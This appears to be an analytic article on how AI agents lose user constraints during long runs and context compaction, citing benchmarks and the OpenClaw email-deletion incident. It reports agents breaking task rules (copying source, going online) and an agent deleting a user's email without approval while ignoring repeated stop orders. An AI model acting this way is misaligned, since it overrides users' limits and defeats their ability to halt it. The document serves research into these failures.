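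These tests also use direct questions about the fact, whereas an agent usually has to remember a constraint that nobody mentions. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewrote the questions as tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym", which requires the gym's name. Accuracy fell. In systems that search their memory, most of the drop came from failed searches, because the request didn't specify what to look for. Systems that keep their whole memory in the prompt more often had the value but failed to use it. Most wrong replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

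### Errors that spread through a run

When an agent has no external memory, an investigator has to trace the error through the turns of the interaction. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 data-analysis tasks created from notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Each task has about 33 turns, and the agent works in a notebook that keeps its variables between turns. Requests depend on earlier turns, on average as far as 11 turns back.

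The definitions also change. A user might define active customers as those with at least 10 sessions, raise the cutoff to 20 for all further analysis, ask for a single result with a cutoff of 5, and then return to the original definition. The five models correctly answered 44% of turns that established something new and 22% of turns that returned to an earlier version. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48% over all tasks. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points from the first tenth of a task to the last.

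Xu and colleagues define three kinds of error specific to long runs. In a context memory error, the agent fails to recall or use relevant earlier information. In a state management error, it selects, updates or restores the wrong version of the analysis. In a cascade error, such as the 40% answer at turn 20, the current turn is correct in itself but relies on a wrong result from an earlier turn.

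OpenAI's Codex labeled 3,207 wrong answers from 33 of the tasks, using these three categories and others such as coding and planning errors. The three long-run categories accounted for 52% to 69% of each model's wrong answers, with GPT-5.4 lowest and Kimi K2.6 highest. Cascade errors were the largest group, and context memory errors were less common. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is maintaining the correct state rather than retrieving earlier information.

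The labels don't fully support this, because they are assigned to wrong answers rather than original mistakes. If the analyst asks three more questions that depend on the refunds, one forgotten filter produces four cascade errors. The forgotten filter gets no label, because the answer at turn 5 was correct. Context memory errors may therefore be the first error more often than the totals suggest.

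A cascade can also start with a mistake other than forgetting. If a coding mistake at turn 3 corrupts a column, every later answer that uses the column is a cascade error and counts toward the 52% to 69%. That share is good evidence that mistakes spread through long runs, but it doesn't measure how often agents lose constraints.

### Clearing the agent's workspace

Xu and colleagues also tried a repair. They reran GPT-5.4 on the tasks and, once per task, deleted all variables and intermediate results in its notebook. The conversation stayed in context, so the agent could rebuild what it needed. In the order example, this would delete the table that still contained refunds, and the agent might notice the filter when it built a new one.

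The researchers grouped the tasks by how well the agent had done on the later turns without the reset. With the reset, accuracy rose slightly on tasks where the agent had done badly or moderately well, and fell substantially where it had done well. They take this to mean that a reset helps when it clears bad results and hurts when it clears good ones.

This explanation is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if the reset did nothing. The researchers used the first run both to form the groups and to measure the change, and an unusually bad or good run tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A second run without a reset would show how large this effect is.

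### Who assigns the labels

To check Codex's labels, people relabeled 200 of the errors without seeing what Codex had chosen. They agreed with Codex in 81.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.75 implies a chance agreement of about 25%, since (0.815 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) is about 0.75. By the usual conventions, this is substantial agreement between people and Codex. Three people each labeled about a third of the cases, so this kappa doesn't measure how often two people would give the same error the same label. They also discussed cases they were unsure of before settling on a label, which may have raised the agreement.

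Two people could easily label the forgotten filter differently. It fits the definition of a context memory error because the agent failed to use an earlier instruction, and that of a state management error because the agent failed to update the analysis. The labels overlap because the first describes what the agent overlooked and the second describes the resulting mistake. Agreement was also weaker when each category counted equally (macro-F1 of 0.62 out of 1), so the labels for some of the rarer categories are less dependable.

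In another check, people saw Codex's label and the evidence for it, then judged whether the label was right. They agreed with the label 89% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included borderline cases. Seeing a reasonable label first probably made people more likely to accept it.

A model judge can also repeat the same mistake at several stages. Codex turned most of the notebooks into tasks, helped check the reference answers and later labeled the errors. If it interpreted "from now on" as applying to a single question, it could write a wrong reference answer, approve it, and then label an agent's correct response as an error. Expert reviewers examined the tasks and reran the reference code, which reduces this risk. Adding a second model might not reduce it much further, because models with similar training may misinterpret the same phrase.

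Zhu and colleagues also point out that a person or model judging from the record alone may be unable to tell that a memory entry is incomplete without knowing what the agent should have written. Marked evidence solves this problem, but most real runs don't have any.

### First mistakes and later ones

Counting every mistake in a run can lead to a different repair than counting only the first. Suppose 100 failed runs have two mistakes each. The first mistake is in the agent's planning in 50 runs and in one of its actions in 25. The second is in planning in 20 runs and in an action in 65. Actions account for more mistakes overall, 90 compared with 70 for planning, but the first mistake is most often in planning.

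Half of the runs first went wrong in planning, but 90 of the 200 mistakes are in actions and 70 are in planning. An engineer who counted every mistake would therefore work on the agent's actions.

Counts like these would arise if bad plans often led to bad actions. If an agent plans to summarize revenue without removing refunds, it may run the wrong query, save the wrong table and send the wrong report. Fixing the query would leave the plan unchanged, so the agent might make the same mistake in the next one.

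An investigator looking for the cause of a failure needs the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected and that affected the result. This isn't always the agent's first mistake. For example, an agent may open the wrong file, notice and open the right one. If it later forgets a filter, the forgotten filter explains the wrong answer.

### Testing a diagnosis by repair

If repairing a labeled step changes the outcome, that is evidence that the step caused the failure. Chen showed this by restoring a dropped rule to a summary. For the forgotten filter, the most direct test is to return to the state just before turn 20, replace the table with one that excludes refunds, and ask the question again. If the agent then answers 30%, it divided correctly and the error was in the table.

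A single successful repair might be luck, so the investigator also needs a control, in which turn 20 is rerun with nothing changed, and must repeat both versions. If the agent gives 30% as its answer in 9 of 10 runs with the corrected table and in 4 of 10 without it, the correction accounts for a gain of 5 runs in 10.

Restating the filter at turn 20 is easier but gives weaker evidence that forgetting it caused the error. The reminder might lead the agent to rebuild the table from the original data, which would also remove an unrelated coding mistake. The answer would then improve even if the agent had never forgotten the filter.

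A repair can also fail even when the diagnosis is right. If the agent forgot the filter and divided incorrectly, correcting either mistake alone would still leave a wrong answer. The investigator would have to correct both together, and then each separately, to see that both mattered.

To test the original mistake, the investigator has to go back to turn 5, apply the filter there and let the agent continue. A correct answer at turn 20 would be good evidence that forgetting the filter led to the wrong answer. But every reply between the two turns may now be different, and any of those differences could have helped the agent answer correctly. Replacing the table just before turn 20 avoids this problem, but it can't show how the table became wrong.

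## Long coding runs, user sessions and a reported incident

Evidence from realistic use comes mostly from reading what agents wrote and did, because investigators can rarely go back and repair an early turn in a real run. It is weaker evidence about causes than the controlled experiments provide, but it covers runs that last for hours and users who add instructions as they go.

### Rebuilding a program under three rules

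For *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran agents on long tasks from existing benchmarks. They ran every model in OpenCode, an open-source agent program, so that all had the same tools and summarization prompt. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a finished command-line program that it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. It has six hours to write source code that behaves the same way, and a test suite checks the result. The main tasks were to recreate two file managers, broot and nnn.

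The first user message states three rules. The agent must not copy the original program or its source into the submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation rather than one that derives from the reference program or merely passes commands to it. Compaction replaces this message, so a rule stays in the agent's context only if the agent's summary restates it. The summarization prompt instructs the agent to include constraints that should persist.

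On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the summaries, and a researcher labeled 110 of them without seeing Claude's judgments. They mostly agreed, but in 16 of their 21 disagreements Claude counted a rule as present and the researcher did not, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, since the agent writes each summary from the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule. Part of the rise may instead come from the mix of models, because the late summaries come mostly from the models that omit the most rules. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. At the lowest compaction threshold, 160,000 tokens, Opus averaged about 5 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 about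 15 and Codex about 28.

Suppose one model always loses 0.5 rules per summary and another always loses 2.7, and each writes half of the first summaries. The average loss starts at 1.6 and rises to 2.7 once the first model's runs end, although neither model's summaries got worse.

The difference between models is the more reliable finding. Codex left out all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Opus never left out all three. Both GPT models already left out more than one rule on average at their first compaction, so Codex's more frequent compaction doesn't fully explain the difference.

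### Why the scores barely move

Salle and colleagues also varied the threshold at which compaction happened, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Opus and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold, although raising the threshold cut GPT-5.4's compactions from about 15 per run to 2. GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens. Its score on ProgramBench also stayed flat, but on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, it scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens up.

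The tests could have missed a modest loss, because each setting had two runs per task on only a few tasks, and the scores leave out runs that produced no valid submission. For the models with the larger windows, even 380,000 tokens is less than 40% of the maximum, so the results don't show what happens near the limit.

Salle and colleagues attribute the flat scores to what remains on disk. After compaction, a ProgramBench agent can work out what it is building and how far it has got by reading its code and the documentation and by running the reference program to compare outputs. But it can't learn from a half-finished file manager that the internet is off limits. The tests don't check whether the agent followed the rules, so it can forget all three without lowering its score.

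To account for rule violations that the ordinary score misses, the researchers gave a zero to every run in which the agent broke a rule. They did this for ProgramBench and for PostTrainBench, where agents train a small language model. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agent compacted. After the violations were scored as zeros, runs with no compactions averaged 0.03 below the task average, and runs with 32 or more compactions averaged 0.28 below. This decline is weak evidence that compaction caused the violations, because longer runs also give an agent more time to break a rule and each group contained at most three violations per model.

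In another condition, the program saved the full history, including the rules, to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. This did not improve scores, and Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A saved copy can restore a rule only if the agent opens the file, and it has little reason to do so if the summary leaves out the rule.

### Did the agents cheat because they had lost the rules?

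The paper's appendix shows that cheating began before the first compaction for only one of the three models, though the main text doesn't limit the claim to that model. Where cheating began before the first compaction, the summaries could not have caused it to start. For each run that broke a rule on broot or nnn, the researchers searched the log for the earliest violation, such as a command that downloads broot's source code. They then checked whether the latest summary still contained the rule.

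| Model | Runs that broke a rule | Before any compaction | Later, with the rule in the summary | Later, without the rule in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

(One run per model has no verdict on the summary.)

Opus typically broke a rule within about the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400, while the original message was still in its context, so neither compaction nor a long interaction can explain those early violations. Breaking a rule may even contribute to its loss, because an agent that is already copying source code may be less likely to write down the rule against it.

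The two GPT models look more like agents that had lost their rules, but the evidence for this is weak. Of their 18 classified violations after a compaction, 15 (83%) followed a summary that omitted the rule. All the violations in this group broke the ban on internet use, which was missing from 79% of the summaries overall, so the figure would be much the same if omitting the rule had made no difference.

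Salle and colleagues therefore compared the stretches of work between compactions. Agents broke the internet ban in 23 of 1,309 stretches (1.8%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 351 (0.9%) when the summary had kept it. Because the second group had only three violations, the odds of a violation when the ban was dropped could plausibly be anywhere from somewhat lower than when it was kept to nearly seven times as high. The comparison is even less certain because several stretches can come from the same run.

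Chen's agents broke dropped rules far more often, in 38% of runs. Each was asked to do something the rule forbade, whereas a ProgramBench agent may go through many compactions without a reason to go online. Salle and colleagues also chose tasks where cheating was less common, and their comparison excludes every run in which the agent cheated before the first compaction. The small effect in ProgramBench is therefore compatible with the large one in Chen's tests.

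### What users lose in coding sessions

Benchmark tasks are fixed at the start, but people working with a coding agent add requirements and restrictions along the way, often without writing them anywhere else. To measure how many of these survive compaction, Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Each session had been compacted at least once. Claude Sonnet 5 listed 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one.

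The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, or 75.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. How often they lost a constraint depended heavily on its kind. A feature requirement describes something to build, such as a warning that should appear under a certain condition. A process instruction tells the agent how to work, for example by pausing for review between phases. A scope exclusion puts something off limits. The table shows how often the summaries lost each kind and how often the agent later broke a constraint that came up again.

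| Kind of constraint | Lost from the summary | Broken later, if lost | Broken later, if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | 6% | None came up again | 10 of 45 |
| Process instruction | 36% | 4 of 7 | 3 of 19 |
| Scope exclusion | 37% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 19 |
| All kinds, including others | 19% | 7 of 24 | 26 of 137 |

Salle and colleagues give much the same explanation as Ying and colleagues gave for the loss of prohibitions, which is that the agent can continue its task without them. The judging may exaggerate the contrast, because a constraint counted as preserved if the summary stated or clearly implied it. A summary that describes a finished feature implies the requirement to build it, but when an agent obeys "don't touch the login page", there is no resulting work for the summary to describe.

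Half of the lost constraints never came up again, so losing them did no visible harm. Agents broke 29% of the lost constraints that did come up, compared with 19% of those the summary had kept, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider for process instructions, but with so few cases, a gap that size would appear by chance about 6% of the time. It was also the widest of several gaps, which makes chance a more likely explanation.

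Of the 33 violations, 26 involved a constraint that was still in the summary. If agents had broken the lost constraints at the same 19% rate as the ones still in the summary, there would have been only two or three fewer violations. Some of the 26 may be ordinary programming errors, since a feature that doesn't work as specified also breaks a requirement.

### Why one study found 81% and another 17%

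Compaction kept an average of only 17% of constraints in the histories that Wang and colleagues constructed, but some of the methods included in that average kept almost none. The SWE-chat sessions ran in Claude Code, which writes a structured summary.

The real sessions were also more coherent, because a programmer's constraints usually concern the project being summarized. Wang and colleagues inserted general rules into histories whose other content gave no reason to include them in a summary. Salle and colleagues excluded vague goals and instructions from finished tasks, which moved the average in the opposite direction.

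The constraint's position probably also matters. In the constructed histories it was in the first message, where retention is worst, but real users can state a constraint at any point, including just before compaction.

The gap is much smaller when the constraints compared are more alike. The inserted rules mostly governed how the agent should behave, as process instructions do. Claude Code's summaries kept 64% of process instructions, not far from the roughly half of inserted rules that GPT-5.4-mini kept in Wang and colleagues' tests. On ProgramBench, where every rule restricts how the agent may work, the first summary lost 31% of the rules, close to the 37% loss for scope exclusions in the user sessions. The 81% figure is therefore a poor guide to whether a summary will keep a prohibition.

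Neither study shows how much each difference contributes. A researcher could find out by inserting the same rules at the same positions in both sets of histories and giving both to the same summarizers.

### The deleted email

The best-known report of a lost constraint comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she wrote on X that an agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to wait for approval. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a messaging app. Wang and colleagues re-created this case in the laboratory.

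Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots, which show the agent running commands on a mailbox. One command included a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a "keep list". At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, in different words, but it carried on. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

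The screenshots record what the agent did, but the explanation of why it did so is Yue's own. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but she said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The laboratory re-creation produced the same failure, which makes her explanation plausible, but it can't show what happened on her computer.

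The agent's later reply to Yue is poor evidence for or against her explanation. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Taken literally, this would mean that the instruction had survived. But Yue's question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, and a model can easily produce an apology that fits the question.

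Another possible cause is a conflicting instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply to someone who suggested she had told the agent to be proactive. She wrote that she had deleted all such instructions she could find in its files, but added, "Maybe I missed something". Both explanations could be right. If compaction removed the order to wait while a file still contained an instruction to be proactive, the agent would have been left with only the instruction to be proactive.

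The agent may also have carried over permission from an earlier job. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to check this inbox too. If a summary merged the two jobs, the agent could have treated Yue's request for suggestions as a request to clean up the inbox.

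The orders to stop were new, so losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored them. They may not have reached the model until it had finished a series of commands. Tom's Hardware also reports that, according to readers, OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Yue's messages contained other words, so they may not have triggered it.

Accounts of the damage differ. In the reply that Landymore quotes, the agent said it had trashed and archived "hundreds" of emails. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that more than 200 were deleted. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted Yue's "entire inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete"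 emails, and attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. The wording matters because people can usually recover trashed or archived email, at least for a while. All these accounts draw on what Yue posted, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation.

### The logs that would settle the cause

OpenClaw keeps records that could test Yue's explanation. Its *Compaction behavior and settings* describes a later version of the program than the one she used. In that version, each compaction saves a transcript entry that contains the summary and marks the first message kept in full. Separate logs record when automatic compaction starts and finishes. The documentation warns that an estimate of how full the context is doesn't prove that compaction happened, and advises users to check the transcript entries and the count of completed compactions.

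If Yue's transcript has such an entry, an investigator could check whether it comes after her instruction and before the first unapproved action. To show that the agent lost the instruction this way, the investigator would also have to find it missing from both the summary and the messages kept in full. If either still contained the instruction, the agent broke a rule that was in its context.

A missing instruction would still not prove that its loss caused the deletions. The investigator would also need to check the instruction files the agent loaded for a leftover order to be proactive, and find out when the orders to stop entered the model's context. The strongest test would be to restart the agent several times from the saved summary, on a copy of the mailbox, with and without the instruction to wait. If the agent deleted email only when the instruction was absent, Yue's explanation would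 be essentially right.

### What developers promise about compaction

According to current developer guides, OpenClaw's compaction now gives the summarizer a sample when the older history is too long to read whole. The sample includes the newest messages word for word, older user messages and evenly spaced stretches of the rest, which should favor a user's instructions over bulky tool results. The program also checks the summary's structure, pending requests and exact identifiers, and warns the user if the summary still fails after further attempts. The listed checks do not cover limits or prohibitions, so a summary that omits the order to wait might well pass.

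After compaction, according to Anthropic, Claude Code rereads up to five of the files that Claude has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. This step favors the work in progress and restores the same kind of information that ProgramBench agents recovered from disk. Anthropic tells users to put any rule that must persist in the project's main instruction file. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can have compaction keep recent turns word for word, which protects a spending cap the user gave a few turns ago but not one given at turn 1.

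OpenAI promises in its guide that automatic compaction preserves the descriptions of tools a developer adds during a conversation, even after repeated compactions, along with the latest settings for reasoning effort and output format. For the rest of the conversation, it promises only that the compacted item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". A limit that a user stated in ordinary words falls under this looser promise. The item is encrypted, as in Codex, and xAI returns a similar one for its Grok models.

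These guides explain mechanisms but do not report what share of constraints survives. Even where the compacted item is encrypted, outsiders can test whether a constraint survives by compacting the same history with and without it, then comparing how the model responds to a request that would break the constraint.
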